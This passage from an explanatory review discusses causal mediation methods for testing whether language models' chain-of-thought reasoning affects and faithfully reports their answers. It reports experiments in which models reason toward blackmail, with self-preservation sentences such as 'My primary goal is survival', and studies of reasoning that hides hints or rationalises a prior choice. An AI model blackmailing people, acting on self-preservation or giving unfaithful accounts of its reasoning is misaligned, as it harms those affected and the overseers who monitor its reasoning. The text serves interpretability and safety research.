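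The model's own sentences from other runs had no more effect than handwritten ones, so the effect probably depended on whether a sentence fitted its context rather than on the model's style. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences using the model's token probabilities, and these too had less effect than resampled ones.

However, the sentences compared differ in meaning as well as in source. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could refer to anything. One resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", written straight after the model had considered a particular plan. The resampled sentence may have had more effect because its objection was more specific. The immediate effects also differed less than the final outcomes did. In the blackmail scenario, 67.4% of resampled sentences and 62.0–64.7% of the others led to an immediate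 change of plan.

The pattern partly reversed on mathematical problems, where 32.3% of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on their context than strategic considerations do. Experiments with off-policy text therefore do not always underestimate the effect of reasoning, and no single correction factor would make old results comparable with new ones.

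Another way to avoid awkward edits is to use a whole text that the model wrote for a nearly identical prompt. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model reason about each history.

| History in the prompt | Reasoning | Pairs in which the model moved the file |
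|---|---|---|
| File unlocked | Written for the unlocked file | 45 of 114 |
| File locked | Written for the unlocked file | 43 of 114 |
| File locked | Written for the locked file | 0 of 114 |

The total effect of the lock is 45 pairs, or 39 percentage points, and 43 of them remain when only the reasoning changes. By this count, about 96% of the effect passes through the reasoning. But when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the explicit statements about the lock, the model's action changed in just one pair. Those edits left the rest of the text unchanged, including any plan based on the old value. The difference between the two results may therefore depend less on who wrote the words than on how much of the argument changed.

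### Checklists that people can edit

In some systems, users edit the model's reasoning as part of normal use. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, studied models that fill in a structure, such as a checklist, before giving a decision. This is meant to let a doctor or teacher correct an item and have the decision change accordingly. The study used four tasks in which a fixed rule derives the decision from the structure, so every edit has one correct consequence. In one task, the model marks the items of a grading scheme as true or false and then adds up the points.

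They tested 12 models and checked whether each decision agreed with the structure before and after an edit. The results below are their figures averaged over the models.

| Task | Structure | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit | Agreement both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false items with points | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
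| Checking statements against a table | A database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Values of variables at each step | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns of percentages, and conclude that models use the structures as influential context but not as stable mediators. That gap exaggerates the effect of editing, because it can be large even if edits make no difference. A model that applies the rule correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors before and after the edit, will be right both times in only 49% of cases, a gap of 21 points. Comparing agreement before the edit with agreement after it is more informative. Agreement fell by 5 to 16 points in three tasks and rose by 19 in the table task.

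The clearest sign that models bypass the structure comes from the task of predicting a program's output. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave answers that matched its own trace of the program 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. It could presumably work out the output from the program itself, which was still in the prompt. This may be better for users, since the edited trace was wrong about what the program does.

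In a further test, eight models passed the structure to an external tool, which applied the rule for them. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, although for program outputs they attribute the gap to models computing the answer directly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the tool does the calculation for the model and also receives only the structure, which stops the prompt from influencing the decision by any other route. The test then measures only whether the model copies the edited structure correctly.

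Telling models that someone might have edited the structure, and that it took priority over the rest of the prompt, had mixed results. The strongest wording raised the share of cases in which Qwen-3 8B agreed both times from 52% to 63% in grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in claim-checking. Training the same model to prefer answers that follow the edits raised the share to 73% in grading and left it almost unchanged, at 29%, in claim-checking. Such training may make a checklist more useful as a control, but it also changes the model, so the result does not show how the original model used its checklists.

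### Why the front-door criterion does not apply

Somov and colleagues base their framework on Pearl's front-door criterion, which sets three conditions for the front-door adjustment discussed earlier:

- The treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator.
- Nothing confounds the effect of the treatment on the mediator.
- Holding the treatment fixed removes all confounding between the mediator and the outcome.

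With the input as the treatment, the last two conditions are reasonable for a single model whose full prompt the researcher controls. But the first condition fails under Somov and colleagues' description, in which the model predicts its decision from both the input and the structure. The shortcut they are looking for is a direct effect of the input on the decision, which the front-door criterion rules out.

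The invented example from the first section shows how large the error can be. There, hinted reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer from 0.10 to 0.40 without the hint in the prompt and from 0.30 to 0.90 with it. If half of the prompts contain the hint, the front-door formula averages each reasoning text's effect over the two kinds of prompt:

(0.40 + 0.90)/2 − (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45

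The true total effect is 0.80. The formula gives the average of the two indirect effects, 0.30 and 0.60, and leaves out the direct effect.

This mistake does not invalidate the experiment, because Somov and colleagues did not need the front-door formula. They changed the structure themselves while holding the input fixed. This directly measures a controlled effect of the mediator, but not the share of the input's effect that passes through the mediator.

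### What resampling can reach

Resampling is the best available remedy for questions about a model's ordinary reasoning. Only sampling noise then determines which sentence comes next, so comparing what follows different sentences is like comparing randomised groups. Researchers can select sentences by their content without biasing the comparison, as long as they ignore what the model wrote afterwards when selecting.

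However, resampling can only choose among sentences the model already tends to write. If a suitable sentence appears once in 10,000 samples, finding 100 of them takes about a million samples. A model that has just written 511 will almost never continue with 611, so resampling could not replace Kang and colleagues' edits. If the sampler always takes the most likely token, there are no alternatives to choose from.

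Resampling also cannot detect the effect of a statement that never varies. Suppose a model solving a chemistry problem states the correct boiling point of water in every sample. The answer may depend entirely on that number, but resampling cannot show this because no sample contains a different one. To test the dependence, the researcher has to write in a wrong value, which the model may then treat as a mistake.

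Resampling also doesn't show how a model will respond when a person overrules it. A doctor who corrects an item on a model's checklist replaces it with something the model may have been very unlikely to write. To predict the model's response, researchers need to test edits like the doctor's, even if the model uses an edited checklist differently from its own.

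## Can the effect of one step, or of what the text means, be isolated?

Researchers who edit a number or resample a sentence usually want to know what that part of the reasoning does. They may ask how much of a hint's effect passes through one sentence, or through a feature such as whether the reasoning mentions the hint. With the prompt fixed, nothing confounds the link between the whole reasoning text and the answer. But when the mediator is only one sentence or feature, the rest of the text can be a confounder, because it can affect both the mediator and the answer.

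### A sentence and the text before it

Let M now be a single sentence and L everything the model wrote before it. Any reasoning after M is part of how M affects the answer. For a fixed question c,

L(a) = f_L(a, c, U_L)

M(a′) = f_M(a′, c, L(a′), U_M)

Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, c, L(a), m, U_Y)

The hint changes the earlier text, which affects both the sentence and the answer. L is therefore a treatment-induced confounder, like pneumonia in the AZT example. Cross-world independence fails because M(a′) and Y(a, m) both depend on the noise U_L, one through L(a′) and the other through L(a). The average needed for natural effects is again

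E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, l, m] · P(m | a′, l′) · P(L(a) = l, L(a′) = l′)

Anyone who can run the model can estimate the first two factors. The third is the probability that a run would begin with text l under one prompt and l′ under the other, and it depends on how the sampler's noise is matched between the two runs.

### Three samplers and three answers

In an invented example, a model's reasoning has two sentences. The first states either a date or a place, and the second draws a conclusion from that fact. The first sentence states the date in 60% of runs without the hint and 40% of runs with it. Without the hint, the model never gives the hinted answer. With the hint, it always gives that answer if both sentences concern the same fact. If they concern different facts, the mismatch prevents it from giving that answer.

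In ordinary runs the sentences always match, so the total effect of the hint is 1. To find how much of that effect passes through the second sentence, a researcher needs E[Y(1, M(0))], the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is present but the second sentence is the one the same run would have produced without it. This equals the probability that the model recalls the same fact in the first sentence under both prompts.

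| How the sampler uses its noise | Same fact under both prompts | Direct effect | Indirect effect with the hint in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise for both prompts | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated noise for each prompt | 48% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| One random number, options listed from most to least probable | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

Gumbel-max is the earlier sampler that adds noise to each option's log-probability. The sampler in the last row draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes down the list until the probabilities add up to at least that number. Without the hint, the date comes first on the list, so the sampler picks the date if the number is below 0.6. With the hint, the place comes first, so the sampler picks the place for the same number. If the number is above 0.6, it picks the place without the hint and the date with it, so the two prompts never yield the same fact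 with the same number.

All three samplers produce the same texts with the same frequencies under each prompt, but the share of the hint's effect that passes through the second sentence is 20%, 52% or 100%, depending on the sampler. If the researcher moves both sentences together, they always match and the model still gives the hinted answer, so the indirect effect through the whole text is zero. The apparent effect of the second sentence alone comes from mismatches between the two sentences, which never occur in ordinary runs.

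### What the choice of sampler can settle

Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities alone do not determine the text a model would have written. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* follows Pearl in distinguishing intervening on a model from asking how a particular sentence would have read after the intervention. Answering that question requires the joint distribution of the original and altered texts.

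A researcher can look up which sampler a system uses. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* notes that PyTorch, a popular software library, uses a Gumbel-max sampler by default. This gives the third factor a definite value, but researchers can probably learn little about the model from it. Two companies could run the same weights with different samplers, see identical behaviour, and report different indirect effects for the same sentence.

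The usual argument for Gumbel-max is that it changes no more than necessary. The model would write the same token under the new prompt unless that token had become less likely relative to some alternative. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always raises the probability of the observed token. Chatzi and colleagues cite critics who argue that whether this stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that researchers should justify it with domain knowledge.

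In the researchers' own example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a magical island and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. When they reused the original noise, it began almost identically but ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. They also tried a sampler that goes through the vocabulary in a fixed order, and its rewritten texts differed more from the originals than those produced with Gumbel-max.

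The researchers used the same technique to study bias. They had a model generate fictional census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the original noise. With Llama, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their recorded sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. The number of individual incomes that change depends on the sampler, but the average income under each version of the prompt does not. Similarly, when evaluators compare two models, sharing noise between them leaves the difference in their average scores unchanged but can change how often one beats the other on the same question, even with unlimited samples.

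### Effects that do not depend on matching

If the model always writes the most probable token, the ambiguity disappears because L(0) and L(1) each have one value. The researcher can generate both texts and move the sentence from one to the other. The result is a natural effect for that way of running the model. The researcher may learn little from it about the same model with ordinary sampling, and the sentence may still be very unlikely in its new context.

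Another option is to take the sentence from a separate run. The text that preceded it there is then independent of the earlier text in the run that receives it, and the sentence is a random draw from the distribution of M(a′). This gives an interventional effect, which *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) recommends for studies with several mediators because a randomised trial could guarantee its assumptions. In the example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.48 when the second sentence comes from a separate run without the hint and 0.52 when it comes from a separate run with the hint, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.04. The direct effect is 0.48. The two effects add up to 0.52 instead of the total effect of 1 because a randomly drawn sentence may not match the earlier text, even when both runs contain the hint.

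Researchers can also avoid the problem by moving text from the beginning. An opening passage has no earlier reasoning outside it, so the argument for the whole text applies to it too. Suppose they place the first sentence of a randomly chosen hinted text after the plain question and let the model continue, then do the same with the first two sentences, and so on. For the running example, the results might be:

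| Hinted sentences placed after the plain question | Probability of the hinted answer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | |
| First | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| First two | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The increase of 0.15 compares two ways of writing the second sentence after the same hinted first sentence, with and without the hint in the prompt:

E[Y(0, L(1), M(1, L(1)))] − E[Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(1)))]

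Only L(1) appears, so no matching is needed. This is close to the partial effect that Steen and Vansteelandt identified in the job-search trial. The three increases add up to 0.30, the natural indirect effect through the whole text. But if the hint changes the second sentence only by changing the first, this method attributes the resulting effect to the first sentence. Macar and colleagues moved reasoning in this way, but they chose texts that had reached the hinted answer, so their increases do not add up to the hint's indirect effect.

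### One meaning, many texts

Researchers often care more about what the reasoning means than about any particular sentence. They may define M as 1 if the text mentions the hint and 0 otherwise. L is then the rest of the text, which may come before or after the mention, and it is again a treatment-induced confounder. For example, a hint may lead the model to cite different evidence, which affects both whether it mentions the hint and which answer it gives.

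A feature of the text can also take several forms with different effects. Suppose half of the texts that mention a professor's hint accept it and half argue against it. The model gives the hinted answer after 90% of the texts that accept the hint, 10% of those that argue against it and 50% of those that never mention it. On average, mentioning the hint makes no difference, because accepting it raises the probability of the hinted answer by 40 percentage points and arguing against it lowers the probability by the same amount. If another prompt led the model to accept the hint much more often, mentioning it would seem to have a large effect.

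Medicine has the same problem. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses the EXACT trial, which compared rehabilitation with advice alone. The mediator was physical activity, classed as low or high, and the outcome was how well patients could use their legs. The analysis assumes that every way of reaching a given activity level has the same effect, which was at best approximately true. Swimming and heavy lifting could both put a patient in the "high" group but may affect an injured leg differently.

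VanderWeele worked out what a mediation analysis estimates when researchers record the mediator's level but not its version. If confounding is suitably controlled, the estimated indirect effect is still a kind of mediated effect. The estimated direct effect is harder to interpret because it includes any effect the treatment has by changing the version. For example, if a hint affects the answer by changing how the model argues, but not whether the argument mentions the hint, an analysis of mentions counts that effect as direct even though all of it passes through the text.

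Macar and colleagues treated the kinds of sentence in a model's reasoning as mediators. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using eight résumés and changing only the name and email address. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each résumé and name, and grouped sentences with similar content. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, tended to discourage an interview. For each résumé, a regression predicted the decision from the candidate's implied ethnicity and gender and from which kinds of sentence appeared. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and white men, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

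That percentage depends on assumptions that the prompt alone does not guarantee. The researchers observed which sentences appeared rather than assigning them, and an early sentence can affect both later sentences and the decision. In one of their examples, texts that contain "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision. To estimate the effects of particular kinds of sentence, they therefore had the model continue from just before and just after the sentence, and compared how often each led to an interview. Sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to favour the decision that group received more often, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.25).

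### Reasoning that already contains the answer

Using the whole text as the mediator avoids these problems, but if the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the model only has to copy that answer. A commenter on the loan experiment was surprised that as few as 85% of decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality. In the commenter's own small tests, freezing the whole reasoning text left no direct effect. The commenter suspected that this happens whenever the text includes the conclusion, and proposed looking for a narrower mediator.

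Suppose a model selects C as soon as it reads the hint, writes reasoning that ends in C, and copies that letter into its answer. Changing the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed doesn't change the answer, so the hint's direct effect is zero and its whole effect is indirect. The result would be the same if the model had reached C through the reasoning. The estimate is correct in both cases, but it mostly reflects the last few words of the reasoning.

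One remedy is to cut the text just before it first states a conclusion. The mediator is then still an opening passage, so the cut does not bring back the confounder. But the model may imply its choice long before stating it, and the result depends on where the text is cut. If no text is transplanted, the hint's whole effect is direct by definition, while nearly all of it is indirect if the transplanted text ends in the answer. Reporting the effect at several cuts is more informative than reporting a single percentage, because it shows whether the hint's influence builds up during the argument or appears only with the conclusion.

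### Removing an idea until it stays away

Deleting one sentence may not remove its content, because the model can write the same idea again. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly to deal with this. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and found the most similar sentence in the new text. If the match was close enough, they removed that sentence too and let the model continue from there. An idea's "resilience" is the number of rounds before it stops reappearing.

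They applied this to the blackmail scenario with four models, using 20 texts per model that led to blackmail and 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. The researchers then used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical, to compare the model's responses in runs where the idea never returned with its responses when the original sentence was present. The divergence was only about 0.001–0.003 for self-preservation and higher for sentences that formed a plan. When they removed each sentence only once, all categories looked about equally important.

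However, keeping only runs in which an idea never returns selects runs by what the model wrote later. Suppose a model commits blackmail in half of its runs whether or not a planning sentence is present, and every run that ends in blackmail states the plan somewhere. Among runs that never state the plan, the rate of blackmail is zero. The sentence then seems to have a large effect, although removing it does not change the overall rate of blackmail. The high scores for planning sentences may partly reflect this selection.

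Separate evidence supports the result for self-preservation. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten or resampled self-preservation sentences, the rate of blackmail barely changed. They still describe this as a null finding, since a concern for survival could influence the model internally without depending on these sentences. The method also relies on an automatic measure of similarity, with the median as the cut-off, to decide whether two sentences have the same content.

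### Scoring every step

Resampling is expensive, so Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It takes one finished text, removes each sentence in turn and measures how much less likely the later sentences become. The rest of the text stays as it was, so the model only has to compute probabilities and never writes anything new. The method then fits a linear equation for each sentence t:

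score of sentence t = γₜ + Σₛ βₛₜ · Iₛ

The score of a sentence t is the average log-probability of its tokens. Iₛ is 1 if an earlier sentence s is present and 0 if it is missing, and βₛₜ measures how much s supports t. Sentences in the question also have coefficients. The method scores every pair of sentences, but the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of sentences.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four models and five sets of questions. They removed up to 20% of the earlier sentences, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how far the log-probability of the later sentence fell. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, AttriCoT found more influential sentences than methods that need about as many runs. Its closest competitor was Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences and measures the change in the model's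 token probabilities. Asking language models to rank the sentences worked much worse. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses for its ranking.

The coefficients are best understood as controlled direct effects of one sentence on another. Suppose the first sentence calculates 511, the second repeats it and the third uses it. Removing the first sentence leaves the 511 in the second, so the third remains likely and the first sentence's estimated effect on it is small, although without the first sentence the model might never have written the number. A drop in probability also doesn't mean that the answer would change, since the model might reach the same result in different words. Removing sentences also leaves gaps that the model would seldom produce itself. Wei and colleagues list the linear equation and the removal of single sentences as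 limitations. A version that also removed pairs of sentences did slightly better, but its equation still had no interaction term.

Interaction matters when either of two steps would be enough to produce the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small errors in their numbers. In each test, they change the step's own numbers, ask for the answer immediately after it and measure how much the model's confidence changes. A step that repeats an earlier calculation may have no effect when the earlier steps are intact but a large one when they contain errors. The "True-Thinking Score" is the average size of the two effects.

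Most steps scored close to zero. For a Qwen-2.5 model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some passages in which a model appears to check its work also had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps "decorative". That conclusion may be too strong, because Kang and colleagues found that a model can turn its attention away from an altered number. The two tests also cover only two versions of the earlier text, so a step could still matter in another version. A step could also influence the answer by changing later steps, and this procedure doesn't measure that effect.

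### Is the hidden state the better mediator?

Some researchers want to look past the words to the network's hidden states, the activations it computes at each token. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, the researchers compare replacing these states at the reasoning tokens with replacing them at other tokens as a control, and they turn the comparison into a CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They take the replacement states from a run without written reasoning, work on one layer at a time and measure the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer. With D for the two drops,

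CMI = (D_reasoning − D_control) / (D_reasoning + D_control)

The index is set to zero if the result is negative or both drops are very small. Drops of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.2.

On general-knowledge questions, the average over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning explains the difference between the two Phi models. These figures come from few questions (20 in the examples shown). Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B also have identical results in every column, which may be a copying error.

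The CMI compares the effect of replacing the reasoning states with the effect of replacing control states, so a CMI of 0.08 does not mean that 8% of an effect passes through the reasoning. If both replacements lower the log-probability by 3, the index is zero, even though the answer depends heavily on both sets of states. An early layer may also have copied the relevant information from the reasoning to other tokens, so that replacing the original states in later layers has no effect. The researchers acknowledge that a low value may indicate that the model bypassed its reasoning, "but not necessarily so".

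Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should study hidden states by default. The paper compares three explanations of why reasoning helps: the reasoning takes place in the sequence of hidden states, it takes place in the written words, or the model just benefits from more computation.

Wang cites research in which a model's hidden states indicated whether its answer would be correct before it had finished writing the reasoning. In other studies, changing a few internal features improved reasoning without any written steps. Similarly, in steering experiments, Zhao and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that could make a model use a step it had ignored, or ignore one it had used.

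The case that the meaning of the text affects the answer is strongest when the answer has to be derived from the text, for example when a separate program executes the written steps. Written reasoning is also easier to monitor when a harmful task is too complex to complete without it. As evidence that the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation, Wang cites a study in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of that benefit on some tasks. This result is hard to explain if the benefit comes from what the words mean.

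Wang also compared the three approaches at equal computing cost.

| Task | Best approach | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K-Platinum) | Changing hidden states | 1.9 |
| Questions that require an explicit search plan (HotpotQA) | Written reasoning | 2.3 |
| Harder mathematics that rewards search (MATH) | More computation | 3.4 |
| Writing programs (HumanEval+) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

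A method can improve accuracy without revealing how the model normally reasons. In a further test that is more relevant to mediation, Wang either corrupted the text and preserved selected hidden states, or preserved the text and disabled those states. Preserving the states was better by 4.9 points on school mathematics, but preserving the text was better by 1.9 points on the questions with an explicit plan. Wang therefore presents hidden states as a default that depends on the task.

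Part of this dispute comes from treating text and hidden states as alternatives when each produces the other. The hidden states determine the probabilities of the next token, and the prompt and the text so far determine the hidden states. Two runs with the same prompt and the same text so far therefore have the same hidden states. If the prompts differ, the hidden states can differ even when the text is the same, and an analysis of the text counts any effect of that difference as part of the direct effect.

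Choosing hidden states as the mediator also brings back the problem of a mediator that contains the answer. Everything that affects the next token must pass through the network's last layer, so mediation by all the hidden states is certain and therefore uninformative. Wang avoids this by selecting particular states and comparing them with control interventions. The remaining states can then confound the link between the selected ones and the answer, but the prompt and text fully determine them, so their values under two prompts need no matching. Replacing only some states creates a harder problem, because it can produce a combination that would never occur in the network otherwise, and the network's response may then be as unusual as its response to an edited sentence.

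## Does a large indirect effect show that the reasoning is faithful?

A hint can have a large indirect effect even if the reasoning is a false account of why the model gave its answer. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The reasoning affects the answer.
- The reasoning reports what influenced the answer, for example by mentioning the professor's opinion.
- The reasoning describes the computation, so that the steps in the text match the steps by which the network reached the answer.

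Mediation analysis tests only whether the reasoning affects the answer. Faithfulness is about whether the report and the description are correct.

Published definitions of faithfulness differ. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. The reasoning must identify every important cause of the answer and correctly describe how those causes worked together. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a method for making reasoning more faithful, instead calls a decision process faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through the reasoning. In mediation analysis, this means there is no direct effect. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that the absence of a direct effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for a true account.

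### False accounts with a large effect

The model described earlier picks option C as soon as it reads the hint and later copies C from its own reasoning. It meets the definition in *CASE*. But if its written argument for C never mentions the hint, the stated reasons played no part in the choice.

A commenter raised this objection to the loan experiment, in which most decisions stayed the same when the applicant's nationality was changed and the reasoning was held fixed. The model may have based its decision on the nationality, written excuses for it, and then used those excuses as a record of what it had decided. Hiding the application from the model when it gives its final decision would not rule this out. The direct effect would be zero by construction, but the nationality could still determine which excuses the model writes.

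A hint can also work through the reasoning without the model deciding anything in advance. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, hints had indirect effects through texts that never mentioned them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave hints out because training rewards correct answers, and mentioning a hint seldom helps to produce one. The paper also describes informal tests in which other models were asked to find the flaw in reasoning that a hint had pushed towards a wrong answer. Even leading models that could easily answer the question on their own often agreed with the flawed argument. A hint can therefore affect the answer through the text without a reader being able to find its influence there.

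### True accounts with little effect

nostalgebraist gives the example of asking a model which language most people in Paris speak. The model can answer without any reasoning, but it may still write, correctly, that Paris is in France and that people in France speak French. If a researcher changes this to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, a capable model will probably still answer French. It would then count as unfaithful on tests that corrupt the reasoning, although it could pass them only by giving a false answer.

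Suppose a model always gives the answer stated in the prompt's metadata and writes that it is doing so. If the metadata stays in the prompt, replacing this reasoning with reasoning written for the question alone doesn't change the answer. The indirect effect with the metadata present is therefore zero, even though the model's report was correct.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model produces it after the conclusion is already guaranteed. They found that models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and not at all for others. They see no strong reason to believe that post-hoc reasoning is faithful, which is weaker than claiming that it is unfaithful. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured influence and faithfulness separately on analytical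 and commonsense questions, and found that the two did not always coincide. Reasoning that did not acknowledge a misleading cue could still guide the model's confidence in its answer.

### Four causal structures

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to link causal structure to faithfulness. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on six arithmetic and logic tasks, giving 24 model-task pairs. For each pair, they tested whether the reasoning affects the answer by keeping the instruction fixed and replacing the reasoning with a correct or corrupted version. They also tested whether the instruction affects the answer directly, by keeping the reasoning fixed and either rewording the instruction or adding a misleading suggestion such as "I think the correct answer is…".

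The accuracy of GPT-3.5 on two of the tasks shows how different the results could be.

| What the researchers changed | Addition | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Replaced the reasoning with correct reasoning | 76.8% | 100% |
| Replaced numbers in the reasoning at random | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Kept the reasoning but added a misleading suggestion | 22.8% | 74.6% |

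The answer depended on the reasoning and not the suggestion in school mathematics, but on the suggestion and not the reasoning in addition problems. Bao and colleagues sorted the 24 pairs into four structures by which effects were statistically significant.

| Structure | Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect the answer directly? | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 4 |
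| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 |

One paper describes a model with a causal chain as reasoning and one with a common cause as explaining an answer it already has. The addition task fits the second description, since more than 60% of GPT-3.5's incorrect reasoning texts, and 74% of GPT-4's, were still followed by the right sum. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally strengthened the effect of the reasoning and weakened the direct effect. These models are now several generations old, so the counts are mainly of historical interest.

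The classification also has limits that do not depend on the models' age. A "no" in the table means only that the test found no significant change in accuracy. Answers that changed from right to wrong could have cancelled out others that changed from wrong to right. The researchers also never changed the question, so isolation does not mean the model ignored it.

The name "common cause" can also mislead. Bao and colleagues call the instruction a confounder of reasoning and answer, which is correct for data that mix different instructions. When the full prompt is fixed, the instruction no longer confounds them, and the structure means only that the prompt affects the answer directly and the reasoning does not affect it. The same applies to a diagram in nostalgebraist's essay, in which the model's "actual reasoning" produces both the text and the answer. If that hidden reasoning happens while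 the network processes the prompt, its influence on the answer is part of the direct effect.

Bao and colleagues expect a causal chain to produce faithful reasoning. But a model that picks C immediately, writes an argument for it, and then copies C from that argument would also fit a causal chain, because its final answer depends on the argument and not directly on the rest of the prompt. Detecting that kind of rationalisation requires evidence about when the model settled on its answer.

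### Is the answer fixed before the reasoning ends?

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in small arithmetic problems, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from the network's activations. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe identified A in 17.9% of problems and B in 50.5%. During the reasoning, both figures rose to at least 97%. The other eight models tested showed a similar pattern.

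Kudo and colleagues then replaced activations at one equation with activations from a different problem, to see whether the model would give the other problem's answer. It often did when the replaced activations were in the later part of the reasoning, but replacing those in the question had little effect. They conclude that the reasoning is faithful. Their evidence concerns the model's computation as well as the influence of the reasoning on the answer, because each value became readable in the network shortly before it appeared in the text.

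The conclusion may not extend far beyond such problems, which the researchers chose because they require written steps. A linear probe can also miss a value that the network stores in a more complicated form. Kudo and colleagues discuss earlier work in which Cox predicted a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning began. They point out that Cox's questions could mostly be answered from general knowledge, and that Cox's probe also struggled on a logical deduction task, which needs step-by-step work.

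Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar divide in much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each reasoning text at many points and tried to predict the final answer by using a probe on the activations, by prompting the model to answer at once, and by giving a second language model only the text so far. They call reasoning "performative" when the probe or the forced answer predicts the final answer much earlier than the second model does.

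On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, but the reader caught up only later. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer throughout. For one question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident when the prompt ended, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance. They then improved at about the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, while for GPT-OSS the reader still lagged, but by less than on MMLU.

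Expressions of doubt seem to carry some information. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in the 215 confident responses as in the others. But these steps did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

On easy questions, some gap between the probe and the reader is unavoidable, because there is no text to read at the start and the researchers told the reader to abstain until the text indicated an answer. A model that recognises the answer and then writes out a correct derivation will look the same as one that invents a justification. Goodfire's online summary, *Reasoning Theater*, explains that "performative" does not mean deceptive. Early commitment shows that the model did not need the reasoning to reach its answer, but the reasoning may still be true.

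Early commitment also doesn't imply a small indirect effect. If the researchers had moved a finished text about the "New World Order" to a prompt with a different question, the model might well have copied the answer from the text.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint, keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a finding that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mention their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava got similar results. In their three smaller models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases, and in nearly all cases when the hint was metadata or black squares. In two larger models, the omission rate fell as low as 65% on one set of questions.

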